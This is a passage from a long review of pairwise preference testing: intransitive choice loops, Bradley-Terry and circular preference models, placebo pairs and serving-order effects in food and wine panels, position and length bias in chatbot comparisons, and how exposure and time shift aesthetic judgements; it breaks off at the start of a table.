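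A stricter test also accounts for moods. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that someone prefers A to B only if, within any time limit, she has chosen A at least as often as B. The woman with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB would fail. She picks A over B two times in three, but A is only one place above B in both of those moods. When she picks B, it is at the top of her order and A is at the bottom, so the choice should be easy and quick. Her fastest choices will therefore tend to favour B, even though A wins overall. The researchers prove that any mixture of consistent orders must fail in this way on at least one pair in the loop, provided that the time a person takes depends only on how strongly she prefers one option at that moment.

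About 19% of the loops in one experiment and 40% in the other passed the stricter test. The rest could be either real or the result of noise. The loops that passed often involved a series of small concessions. One participant usually preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 to a 35% chance of $450, giving up a little money each time for slightly better odds. But when choosing directly between the $400 and $450 gambles, the participant picked the $450 gamble in 60% of trials.

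Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their results "conclusive evidence" of real loops, which seems too strong. Their proof applies to a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but this participant saw each pair only about 20 times. The participant picked the $450 in 60% of trials, or about 12 times in 20, and someone with no preference would pick it at least that often about a quarter of the time. The best evidence is still Birnbaum's student who repeated one loop for eight sessions, though the response times make it less likely that such people are very rare.

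### Pictures and drinks

All of this evidence concerns gambles, where it is easy to trade one number against another or count which option is ahead on more colours. A person choosing between a picture of a harbour and a portrait has no such numbers. She might still compare the pictures feature by feature, but nobody can infer that from how she gambles.

People produce few loops when they choose between pictures. In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025), participants saw every pair from a set of seven photographs and picked the one that evoked more positive feelings. The first set ranged from a lake to a boy with a gun. The choices of 25 participants formed loops in 2.8% of the groups of three photographs. Sixteen new people who saw the same photographs two years later produced none. For another set, whose photographs people found more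 similar in pleasantness, the rate was 4.4% among 48 participants.

Pfefferle and colleagues also let eleven mice choose between drinks. The mice produced no loops when the drinks were as different as almond milk and bitter quinine. When they chose among water and weak solutions of sugar, salt or acid, 32% of the groups of three drinks formed loops, about as many as random choice would give.

Loops therefore become more common as the options become harder to tell apart, as we would expect if noise caused them. But real loops may also need options that are close overall, so that a single feature can decide the choice. Neither this study of photographs nor Kattner and Gast's study of paintings repeated the pairs within a session or tested response times in the way described above, so we can't tell which explanation is right for any one person. Loops are uncommon for pictures, and slips may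 well explain them all. Even less is known about food, since we can infer little from the mice about how someone chooses between two wines.

### Models that can represent a loop

If someone does have a real loop, a single-score model handles it badly. Suppose the woman picks A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each. With equal numbers of choices for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three pictures the same score and predicts that she will pick each picture in a pair half the time, as if she had no preference between them.

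A more flexible model replaces the difference between two scores with a function v(A, B) that takes both items at once. A positive value means that she prefers A, a negative value means that she prefers B, and larger values mean a stronger preference. Swapping the items must reverse the sign, so

v(A, B) = −v(B, A)

The single-score model is the special case v(A, B) = u(A) − u(B). The values for A over B, B over C and C over A then add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. They can't all be positive, so scores cannot represent a loop. Without the restriction, all three values can be 1.4, which gives the 80% in the example.

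Twenty pictures need only twenty scores, but they have 190 values of v, one for each pair. If these values are unrelated, a person's choices between some pairs can't be used to predict the others, so the model has to limit which patterns are possible. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced the General Preference Model, which does this by giving each item a position in space. In its simplest version, the positions lie on a circle like the hours on a clock, and each item beats those less than half a turn behind it. With A at twelve o'clock, B at eight and C at four, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) proposes a related model for games that depend on more than one skill.

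A model that places pictures around a single circle can't represent a fourth picture that beats all three pictures in a loop. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary liking score to the circular part, so a picture with a high enough score can beat everything in the loop, whatever its position on the circle.

Separating the two parts also shows why having no loops doesn't prove that a single score is enough. Singh and Davidov (2026) point out in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that a loop appears only when the circular part outweighs the scores. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the circular part adds 0.6 to A over B, to B over C and to C over A. The woman will pick A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% and A over C 60%, so her majority choices follow the order A, B, C and form no loop. But a Bradley–Terry model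 fitted to equal numbers of choices for each pair predicts about 62%, 62% and 73%, which makes A over C her strongest preference when it is actually her weakest.

The tests of these models mostly leave open whether real people's tastes are partly circular. To show that their model can learn loops, Huang and colleagues constructed the loops themselves from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each chatbot answer is rated on several qualities. They also tested the model on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best of four answers. It scored 57.6% with one base language model and 71.0% with another, compared with 56.4% and 70.1% for the best alternatives.

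Those gains are small, and the benchmark covers subjects such as mathematics, factual accuracy and safety, where there is little reason to expect circular preferences. The researchers highlight questions with several equally good answers, but each base model improves on them by about one point, which, judging from the reported percentages, seems to be one question out of 102. None of these tests involved fitting the model to one person's repeated choices and checking whether the circular part predicts that person's later choices.

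Other developers treat loops as a fault in the data. The system described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps a single score and corrects or gives less weight to labels that form loops and conflict with a more trusted model. This is sensible if the loops are mistakes, but it would erase real ones. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that every individual has a strict ranking, so loops arise only when developers pool different people's choices. By contrast, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats loops in human judgements as established, and builds on the General Preference Model.

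*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober's idea to explain loops in language models' choices as a mixture of several consistent orders. For one person's taste in pictures, a mixture and a model with a circular part could fit the same choice frequencies equally well, but they would predict different choices within a single sitting. If her moods last a whole sitting, the mixture predicts that her choices should follow one order today and perhaps another tomorrow, whereas a real loop should appear both times she goes through the same three pairs.

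## What food and wine panels learned about false preferences and order

A recurring loop may have nothing to do with the pictures. Suppose the woman has no preference among three pictures but always clicks the one on the left. If the harbour appears to the left of the portrait, the portrait to the left of the market, and the market to the left of the harbour, her choices will form a loop, and she will repeat it whenever she sees the same three arrangements. Birnbaum's test would count that loop as real. Food scientists have worked on this kind of problem for decades, and a simple check they use is to serve someone two identical samples and ask which she prefers.

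### How a panel compares two samples

The standards organisation ASTM publishes a procedure for the paired preference test. The organiser writes down what the test is for and whom to recruit, then decides how many people to ask by weighing the risk of declaring a preference that doesn't exist against the risk of missing one that does. Tasters get two samples labelled with codes that shouldn't suggest either one is better. They taste the first, clear their palates with water or a cracker, taste the second, and say which they prefer. Half of them taste one sample first and half taste the other first, which is called counterbalancing.

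The organiser can require a choice or allow the answer "no preference". ASTM notes that the test doesn't directly measure how strong a preference is, or show whether people noticed any difference between the samples. A forced choice between two indistinguishable juices should split about evenly, but so should a choice between two very different juices if half the people love one and half love the other. Allowing "no preference" doesn't reliably separate these cases, because people who can't tell the juices apart usually pick one anyway.

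### Preferring one of two identical samples

A placebo pair is two samples of the same product, presented as if they might differ. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, included such pairs in tests of potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. Most people stated a preference between identical samples, even when they could have said they had none. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the hidden demands of the test. Someone asked which of two samples she prefers will assume that they differ.

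They also tried a 9-point liking scale and a 6-point scale that combined liking with willingness to buy. On a scale, a false preference means giving different marks to identical samples. Both scales produced slightly fewer false preferences than the direct question. The 6-point scale produced the fewest, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its having fewer categories. A coarse scale hides some of the noise without removing it, because two slightly different impressions are more likely to get the same mark.

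Some false preferences may be honest. Two chips from one bag are not quite identical, and according to Thurstone, even the same juice makes a slightly different impression with each sip. A person will then say "no preference" only when the two impressions are close enough that she is willing to call them equal, and people can differ in how close that has to be.

Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people six pairs of grapefruit juices, including three identical pairs. The Americans answered "no preference" for 24% of the identical pairs and the Japanese for 9%. If impressions are independent and normally distributed, these rates imply that the Americans called a tie when their two impressions differed by less than 0.43 of the standard deviation of a single impression, and the Japanese when they differed by less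 than 0.16. The two groups could therefore have tasted the juices in the same way and differed only in how readily they declared a tie.

### Comparing a real pair with a placebo pair

Because so many people state a preference between identical samples, a high rate of stated preferences means little by itself. Daniel and John Ennis proposed estimating the rate expected from identical samples in each product category, which they called the identicality norm. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) examined how to test real results against this norm.

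Imagine that a biscuit company gives 100 people two samples of its old recipe, and asks another 100 to compare the old recipe with a new one:

| Pair | Prefer one sample | Prefer the other | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe twice | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Old and new recipes | 46 | 46 | 8 |

Comparing the second row with the placebo pair suggests that some people care about the change, even though the two recipes tied. If nobody cared, about 20 people should have answered "no preference", and only 8 did. Suppose everyone with a real preference states it, and the rest answer as they would for a placebo pair. Then 30 people really prefer the old recipe, 30 really prefer the new one, and 40 don't care. Of those 40, 16 choose each recipe and 8 say they have no preference, which gives the numbers in the table. Under these assumptions, the new recipe would please as many customers as it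 would annoy, but without the placebo pair the company might conclude that nobody minds the change.

The company should also check whether chance could explain the difference between the rows. If it treats the 40–40–20 split as exact, the chi-square statistic is 9.0, above the significance threshold of about 6. But that split is an estimate from only 100 people. A test that allows for this uncertainty gives 5.98, just short of significance. Christensen and colleagues showed that treating a norm as exact produces too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample, and they identified two tests that work well with samples of ordinary size.

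A norm from the wrong population is also misleading. If 9% of Japanese tasters answered "no preference" when given two different juices, an analyst using the American norm of 24% would think the tasters had noticed a difference, even though the same percentage would have answered "no preference" to identical juices. For the woman ranking pictures, the relevant norm is her own, which would take many placebo pairs to estimate. If she calls a tie on 20% of identical pairs in the long run, she could easily call anywhere from one to seven ties in a set of twenty.

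### Removing the people who state false preferences

The organiser can also use placebo pairs to screen people, dropping everyone who states a preference between identical samples and keeping only those who seem to respond to the food (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011, *Paired Preference Tests*). This often leaves only 20–35% of the original sample, according to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues, 2014). Sung and colleagues lost fewer people when some of the answers were about buying instead of liking. Xia and colleagues kept 80–90% by using unusual instructions and questions to reverse the pressure to find a difference.

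That is a large improvement for a change of wording, and it suggests that most people who state false preferences are responding to the situation and could answer differently in another one. But placebo pairs can't show whether the new instructions also discourage people from reporting real preferences. Someone who always says "no preference", even when she likes one sample better, passes every placebo test. The organiser also needs pairs with a known difference to check that people still report real preferences.

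People may answer inconsistently even when two products really do differ. In Lam, King and colleagues' *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2018), 90 people used three different tests to compare classic with lightly salted chips, and a drink containing 8% sugar with one containing 7%. The group preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink in every test, and fewer than 30% of people chose "no preference" in any test. Yet individuals often gave different answers in different tests, including people who had been consistent within one of them. Lam and colleagues conclude that pooling results is important when the sensory differences are small. A snack company can pool results from many people, but someone trying to learn one person's taste would need many more answers from that person.

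### First or second

In a 1980 study, Dean found that most people preferred whichever sample they tasted first. Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, analysed a test in which 8,000 people in American shopping malls chewed two gums for 12 minutes each, with a glass of mineral water and a six-minute break in between. They preferred the first gum 60.8% of the time overall, 63.4% when they couldn't see the brands and 58.2% when they could.

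The first gum also did better on flavour, texture, aroma and how long the taste lasted. People chose the second gum more often only when asked about a bad quality, which gum stuck more to their teeth. Perhaps they had formed a general liking for the first gum that influenced their other answers. Its advantage was smaller for plainer descriptions, such as which gum was softer or sweeter, where it got about 54%.

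The effect of order is easier to isolate when every sample is identical. For *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences* (2009), Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues told 142 people that they would taste different local wines of one grape variety, then gave each person two to five samples of the same wine. Of the 32 people who tasted two samples, about 70% preferred the first. The first sample also did well in longer sequences, but with four or five samples the last did well too, mainly among people who knew a lot about wine.

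The researchers explain both results by supposing that people compare each new wine with their favourite so far, and that the favourite wins 70% of the time. With five wines, the first has to win four comparisons, which happens 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The last wine has to win only one, so it ends up the favourite 30% of the time. The second wine has to beat the first and then win three more comparisons, which happens only 10% of the time. A bias towards the earlier wine in every comparison can therefore favour the last wine overall. However, this explanation wrongly predicts an advantage for the last of three wines, and each point on the curves for experts and novices comes from at most a few dozen people.

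Other results conflict more directly. Hunt describes a 1972 review by Penny, Hunt and Twyman of 247 food comparisons. The product tasted first led by at least two percentage points in 60 of them, the product tasted second led by that much in 115, and neither led by that much in the other 72. With 200 people per test, chance would produce a lead of that size more than half the time, but it should favour both positions equally, and a split of 115 to 60 is far too uneven for that. In this collection, at least, the product tasted second usually had the advantage.

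### Similar samples and different ones

One possible explanation is that order matters most when the samples are hard to tell apart. In 1956, Mitchell tested four pairs of whiskeys, ranging from identical to very different. The advantage of the whiskey tasted first grew as the pairs became more alike, from a non-significant lead for the most different pair to a highly significant one for the identical pair. Day found no effect of order in 15 comparisons between foods he had chosen to differ widely. Hunt's gum results also fit this explanation if seeing the brand made the gums easier to tell apart.

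Biswas, Labrecque and colleagues (2014), in *Making Choices While Smelling, Tasting, and Listening*, argue that a large difference between samples reverses the preference for the first. They gave 44 restaurant customers two flavoured drinks. When both were lemonade of nearly the same strength, 76% preferred the first. When one was lemonade and the other strawberry watermelon, 30% did. They found the same pattern with chocolates, scents and short pieces of music. They suggest that people get used to a repeated sensation, which hurts the second of two similar samples, and that the memory of an earlier sensation fades, which hurts the first of two different ones.

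This would explain several of the conflicts. Dean and Mantonakis found an advantage for the first of several similar samples, whereas an earlier study by Biswas found an advantage for the last of several different flavours. But it doesn't explain every result. If similar samples favour the first, identical samples should do so most strongly, yet Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear effect of position when 288 people each tried three pairs of identical samples, though they suggest their procedure may have prevented one. Day and Mitchell found that the effect weakened or disappeared with very different samples, rather than reversing.

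The results Biswas and colleagues report are also surprisingly uniform. In each of nine groups of 23 to 45 people who compared two dissimilar products, between 30% and 35% chose the first. Even if the true share were the same for drinks, chocolates and scents, results from groups that small should typically miss it by 7 to 10 percentage points. Independent researchers should therefore repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the reversal. There is better evidence that order can matter more when samples are similar, since several researchers found this separately.

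### Position in the Bradley–Terry model

Position enters the Bradley–Terry model as one extra number, b, which the analyst adds to the liking gap when A comes first:

P(A over B, when A is first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B + b)))

When A comes second, b changes sign. A positive b means the person favours whichever item comes first, and b = 0 gives the ordinary model. On a screen, "first" can mean "on the left".

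Hunt illustrates the problem with made-up figures for two colas. Pepsi gets 73% of the choices when people taste it first and 41% when they taste it second. On the scale of liking scores, 73% corresponds to 0.99, which is the liking gap plus b, and 41% corresponds to −0.36, which is the liking gap minus b. Half their sum is the liking gap, 0.32, and half their difference is b, 0.68. Without the effect of order, Pepsi would win about 58% of the time. With it, two equally liked colas would split 66 to 34 in favour of the one tasted first.

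If everyone had tasted Pepsi first, the data would give only the total of 0.99, and the analyst couldn't separate liking from order. Swapping the positions provides the second equation. The same pair doesn't have to appear in both orders, because the analyst can estimate b from a whole session in which each picture appears sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

Counterbalancing without the extra term stops the bias from favouring either item, but it makes preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose the liking gap and b are both 1. The better-liked item then wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 69% overall. A model that ignores position would estimate the gap as 0.8 instead of 1.

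One person's b is hard to estimate precisely. After 200 choices, the typical error is at least 0.14. Someone who picks the left item from 60% of equally liked pairs has a b of about 0.4, which should be detectable, but someone who picks it from 55% has a b of about 0.2, which could easily go unnoticed. If Biswas and colleagues are right, a single b is too simple. A person could favour the first of two similar items and the second of two different ones, and the two biases could average out to zero. The analyst would then need to let b depend on how similar the items are.

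Some food scientists use repetition to filter answers instead. In a duo-trio test, a person gets a reference sample and then says which of two others matches it. People tend to prefer the one they think is the match. To correct for this, *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications* (2015) had 208 people judge fermented milk twice, with a different reference each time, and counted any answer that changed as "no preference". This rule is easy to apply, but it discards real preferences. Someone who picks her favourite 80% of the time, whatever the arrangement, will change her answer on 32% of repeats. A model with a position term can use all her answers without treating ordinary noise as indifference.

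Comparing each sample with a fixed reference may also reduce the effect of serving order. In *Complementary evaluation approaches for sensory acceptance* (2025), 180 people judged six varieties of cucumber. Serving order affected their ratings of how much they liked each variety, but not their ratings of how satisfying it was compared with a reference cucumber.

### Side by side on a screen

Someone comparing two pictures can look back at the first, unlike a taster who has already swallowed the first wine. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices between AI-generated images, with the sides assigned at random. People chose the left image 50.1% of the time, and the image they looked at first did not predict which one they picked. On average they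 returned to the chosen image 3.3 times and to the other 2.9 times. Explanations of order effects that rely on a tired palate or a fading memory of the first sample therefore barely apply here.

People read two chatbot answers one after the other, but they can reread them. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second of two randomly ordered answers almost exactly half the time, while one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and found that answer A won 49.94% of them. However, it also calls the dataset's construction balanced, and if that means somebody shuffled the labels afterwards, the figure doesn't measure position bias. *MTalk-Bench*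 (2025) found minimal position bias among human judges even for recorded speech, where people can't listen to two answers at once.

These are all averages over many people, so opposite habits could cancel out. In the eye-tracking study, each person made only 60 choices, too few to reliably distinguish someone who tends to pick the left option 60% of the time from someone with no side preference. Randomising the sides and estimating b separately for each person are still worthwhile, and add almost no work.

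In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. Leaving out ties, they preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. That could be position bias, or the better chatbots may have supplied answer A more often. The order of the answers is unclear, and unless it was random, we can't use the totals to separate the two.

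The lesson about "no preference" applies more clearly because it doesn't depend on tasting. The number of ties depends partly on who is answering. In the same data, annotators called 2.0% of the Hindi pairs ties on overall quality, compared with 33.5% of the Urdu pairs. With only 15 annotators for all seven languages, this difference may reflect the habits of a few people.

### When the longer answer wins

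Length bias is harder to isolate than position bias. An experimenter can swap two answers without changing either, so any effect of the swap must be a bias. But making an answer longer also changes what there is to like about it, so an effect of length could be a real preference.

People often choose the longer answer. *MTalk-Bench* found a length bias of 12.9% among people judging recorded speech. Zilinskas and colleagues added differences in length, formatting and language to the Bradley–Terry model, much like the position term. With the other features held fixed, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% better odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into about 52 to 48. More bold text added 11.0% to the odds, and a more varied vocabulary added 16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that a longer answer may simply be more complete.

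*JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to get closer to an actual swap. Lawyers compared pieces of legal work that an AI system had written to different standards, and preferred the better version 66.9% of the time. The better versions were usually longer. For 300 of the comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse version to reverse which document was longer, then asked the lawyers to judge again. The paper estimates that about 66% of the better version's advantage over chance was associated with length. This assumes that being longer helps the better version exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the worse version changed nothing else that mattered.

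Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers about 50,000 votes by people in the UK and US, found the opposite. More verbose answers were slightly less likely to win. Their odds of winning were 0.94 times those of the alternative for each standard deviation of difference in verbosity, or 0.96 times after allowing for which chatbot wrote them. The results may differ partly because Prolific seems to have used a language model to judge verbosity, while Zilinskas and colleagues counted tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The tasks also differed, since Prolific's participants talked to both chatbots about whatever mattered to them.

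In a model of one person's taste, the analyst can estimate the position term b and then leave it out when scoring new pictures or answers, because the side of the screen where an item appears isn't part of anyone's taste. But some people do like long answers, so leaving out the length term would remove part of their taste along with any bias.

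## How tiredness, exposure and time change the answers

A position term corrects for a habit that stays the same across all the woman's choices, but other influences change over time. The picture she has just seen can affect her judgement for a few seconds, her attention may fade within the hour, and her taste may be different some months later.

### The picture before

People rate a painting higher when the one before it was more attractive, as Kim, Burr and Alais found in *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments* (2019). Many would expect a fine painting to make the next one look worse. The University of Sydney's *beauty in the biased eye of the beholder* (2019) reports that each painting appeared 20 times, each time after a different random sequence, so the effect can't come from the paintings themselves.

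Ratings of food pictures show the same pull. In *Positive serial dependence in ratings of food images for appeal and calories*, Alais, Burr and Carlson (2024) had 359 people rate the appeal of 150 foods three times each. The previous food shifted a rating by about one point at most, on a scale that seems to run to 100, and the shift faded when the two foods differed a lot in appeal. It was larger in people whose ratings of the same food varied more. The next food's apparent effect was less than a fifth as large as the previous food's. If neighbouring ratings were similar only because people had generous spells lasting several pictures, the two effects should be about the same size.

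The pull of the previous rating also depends on how similar the pictures are. Pombo and colleagues found no pull among photographs of varied subjects. Among 75 sunsets, each extra point given to the previous picture added 0.12 points to the current rating, and among 75 photographs of one model in one outfit it added 0.18. The fashion photographs also showed a tiny push the other way (0.03), in which people rated a picture lower the more beautiful they had originally found the previous one. Following earlier research, Pombo and colleagues attribute the pull to the rating just given and the push to the picture just seen. A different balance between the two might explain why *Continuous aesthetic judgment of image sequences* (2018) found ratings moving away from the preceding one.

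If the pull comes only from repeating a rating, it shouldn't affect pairwise choices, which involve no rating. But *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* argues that response habits can't fully explain the effect for faces, partly because its participants adjusted a bar with no numbers on it. If liking itself shifts, the shift cancels out when it raises both pictures in the next pair equally, but it may not always do so. *Serial Dependency in Face Attractiveness Perception* (Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg, 2016) found a pull only between consecutive faces of the same sex. By analogy, seeing a lovely harbour could make a person like the harbour in the next pair more, but not the portrait beside it. Shuffling the pairs turns this into noise that averages out over many choices.

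### Tired palates and careless clicks

Tasters tend to give the first sample of a session a higher liking rating than later ones. In *The First Position Effect*, Brömlage, Strack and Volkmer found an average advantage of a quarter of a standard deviation across 80 consumer tests. They consider whether this happens because people are nervous at the start or because their palates are still rested. Experienced participants showed the effect as much as newcomers, which is evidence against nervousness. Trained panels also rated the first sample as slightly more intense, which suggests that later samples do taste weaker.

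In one of the tests, 500 people tried 12 kinds of food over three sessions. Liking rose by about 0.3 points whenever the kind of food changed, as expected if the palate tires of one flavour at a time. But the extra advantage of the first sample in a session fell from about 0.9 points in the first session to 0.1 in the third, which looks more like nerves wearing off. Both explanations may be partly right, and the remedy for both is to serve a dummy sample first and ignore the answer. A few practice pairs could do the same for pictures.

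Pictures don't tire the palate, but choosing between hundreds of them gets tedious. Suppose the woman lapses on a share λ of the pairs and clicks at random when she does. Then

observed share = (1 − λ) × P(A over B) + λ/2

If she would normally pick the harbour 95% of the time, a 10% lapse rate reduces this to 90.5%, and the fitted gap between the liking scores shrinks from 2.94 to 2.25. Smaller gaps shrink by a smaller proportion, with a gap of 1 falling only to 0.89, so lapses distort the scale as well as shrinking it. At this lapse rate, she can't pick the harbour more than 95% of the time in the long run, however strongly she prefers it, so its fitted lead can't exceed 2.94 even with more choices.

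The analyst can estimate the lapse rate λ along with the scores. Pairs with an obvious winner are the most useful for this, since a wrong answer there is probably a lapse. Someone who lapses 10% of the time will get only about one in twenty of these pairs wrong, because half of her random clicks land on the right picture. Even with a hundred such pairs, the estimate of λ is typically off by about four percentage points.

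The loops in Kattner and Gast's study of paintings give a rough ceiling on the lapse rate in a short task. If someone has a fixed order and picks the wrong item with probability e, a share e(1 − e) of the groups of three will form loops. Participants averaged 39 loops in 1,140 groups, or 3.4%, which makes e about 3.5% and the lapse rate about 7%. This assumes that lapses caused every loop. Close pairs surely caused many of them, so the typical participant probably lapsed less often.

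Longer tasks may produce worse answers. In *Comparison Between the Likert Scale and the Visual Analog Scale*, Staderini, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026) had 50 students judge three-dimensional models of children's faces before and after cleft lip surgery. Each student made 2,000 ratings over two sessions. The researchers told the students to turn each model to several angles before scoring each feature, yet the students typically finished in about an hour. Even if that means an hour per session, it allows less than four seconds per rating. Two weeks later, the students' agreement with their own earlier ratings was only slight to fair, although the panel's ratings as a whole were highly reliable. Haste and tiredness are plausible causes, but the study wasn't designed to isolate them.

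### Liking what one has seen before

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people liked made-up words, unfamiliar written characters and photographs of strangers more the more often they had seen them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. Kattner and Gast suggest it may explain why the average painting rating rose from −0.32 to 0.56 after the 190 choices, in which each painting appeared in 19 pairs.

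The rise was uneven across paintings. Before the choices, a painting with twice the worth of another was rated about 1.6 points higher, and afterwards about 1.2 points higher. Together with the higher average, this implies that the least popular painting gained roughly a point and a half while the most popular one hardly moved. Careless answers could also have brought the ratings closer together, but they should have moved the average towards zero, and it moved well past zero. No comparison group rated the paintings twice without choosing in between, so the rise may have come from knowing the whole set by the second round.

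Cutting (2003) offers better evidence that exposure changes choices. He matched pairs of Impressionist pictures and counted how often each appeared in the books of Cornell University's libraries. Students chose the more-published picture 57% of the time, while children showed no such preference. The students may have been recognizing the better picture, so Cutting tested exposure by showing a later class the pictures at the start of 21 lectures, for about two seconds each and without comment. The less-published picture of each pair appeared four times and the other once. At the end of the course, this class chose the more-published picture only 48% of the time.

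That is a shift of about 0.36 in the gap between liking scores, for six extra seconds of viewing. Cutting compared two classes taught two years apart, not randomly assigned groups, so the classes may have differed in other ways. But the shift went in the same direction in 41 of 50 pairs, and it is hard to think of another difference between the classes that would favour the less-published picture so consistently.

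Repeated exposure doesn't always make people like something more. In an experiment that Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, people repeatedly saw paintings by the respected Victorian John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, whose work one critic called a crime against aesthetics. Afterwards, they liked the Kinkades less but didn't like the Millais paintings any less. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* adds that they liked the Millais paintings more, but this isn't in the researchers' own account.

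Meskin and colleagues conclude that quality matters as well as familiarity, and they suggest repeated viewing as a rough test for bad art. Two painters are too few to establish this, since Kinkade and Millais differ in many ways besides quality. The researchers also say that, while looking for more bad art for a follow-up, they dropped the painter Armen Eloyan because they had come to like his pictures. If they drop every supposedly bad painter whose work they like more after repeated viewing, they will find that bad art doesn't improve with viewing, whether or not that is true.

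Other results are small and inconsistent:

- In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, artworks from an earlier session got an average liking of 3.4, against 3.2 for new ones.
- *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* found no mere exposure effect for portraits.
- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, found no significant change in beauty judgements when people saw photographs a second time.
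- In the experiments by Pombo and colleagues, ratings of sunsets fell by about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale when people rated them again, while ratings of the fashion photographs rose by about 0.1.

If repeated viewing makes a person like all the pictures more by the same amount, their pairwise choices don't change, because the differences in liking stay the same. But if a program shows harbours four times as often as portraits, some of the harbours' lead may come from repetition. Showing everything equally often prevents this, though the person can still tire of some pictures faster than others.

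### Whether choosing changes liking

Choosing between the pictures might itself change what the woman likes. In a 1956 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm, women rated household products, chose one of two to keep, and then rated the products again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one. The usual explanation is that people justify their choices to themselves.

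Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected in 2010 that this pattern would appear even if nobody's liking had changed. Suppose the woman gives the harbour and the portrait 5 out of 7 each. Her ratings are noisy, so she probably likes one of them a little more and will usually choose that one. When she rates them again, the chosen picture will tend to score higher, because her choice reflected a difference that the first ratings missed. If her ratings are as noisy as the beauty ratings Pombo and colleagues studied, this alone should put the chosen picture about half a point ahead.

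To demonstrate the problem, Chen and Risen had some people choose only after they had finished both rounds of ratings. The choice couldn't have affected those ratings, yet between the two rounds the items people later chose still rose relative to the ones they rejected. A gain in Brehm's design is therefore evidence that choosing changes liking only if it is larger than the gain in a control group like this one.

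Choice blindness experiments avoid the objection. In 2014, Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated their face-swapping trick, then had people choose between the same two faces again. People became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. Selection can't explain this change, because it went against their first choice. So a nearly arbitrary click early in a session could become a mild preference by the end. The model would then fit her later choices well without revealing that the preference began with the click.

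### A taste that keeps learning

Over months, her taste may change without any help from the experimenter. Aleem, Correa-Herran and Grzywacz (2020), in *A Theoretical Framework for How We Learn Aesthetic Values*, treat liking as a prediction of reward, which might be pleasure or the approval of other people. In their simulations, a picture has two features, balance and complexity, each between 0 and 1. A person multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to predict the reward. After each picture, she adjusts the weights:

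new weight = old weight + rate × motivation × (reward − prediction) × feature

Suppose a viewer's weights on complexity and balance are both 0.5, and she sees a picture with a complexity of 0.8 and a balance of 0.4. She predicts a reward of 0.6 but gets 1.0. If her learning rate times her motivation is 0.1, the weight on complexity rises to 0.532 and the weight on balance to 0.516. With no motivation she learns nothing, so two people who see the same pictures can develop different tastes because different pictures engage them.

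The weights never quite settle, because rewards vary by chance and every picture moves them a little. Different weights can also give the same prediction. Weights of 0.25 on complexity and 1.0 on balance, for example, still predict 0.6 for the picture above. Her taste could drift some way toward those weights without causing errors on similar pictures that would correct it. But for a picture with a complexity of 0.9 and a balance of 0.1, the old weights predict 0.5 and the new ones about 0.33. If people learn like this, a retest with familiar kinds of pictures could miss a change that unusual ones would reveal.

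Aleem and colleagues tested the model in simulations, not on people, using rewards they chose themselves. The model explains how a taste could drift, but it can't predict how far one person's taste will move in a year, because its time steps don't correspond to days or weeks.

### Telling a changed scale from a changed taste

When someone's ratings of pictures change, she may like the pictures differently or just be using the scale differently, for example by giving more generous marks or using the ends of the scale more. Pairwise choices avoid changes in scale use because she judges both pictures at the same moment and by the same standard. Changes in how much she likes the pictures can still affect her choices, because they can alter the gap in liking between the two.

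Reference pairs help to show what has changed. The organiser repeats these pairs at intervals, such as at the beginning and end of a session or every few months. Suppose the person choosing initially picks a foggy harbour over a portrait 88% of the time, and a foggy field over a market 27% of the time. The table shows how three different changes would affect those percentages.

| What changed | Harbour over portrait | Field over market |
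|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 27% |
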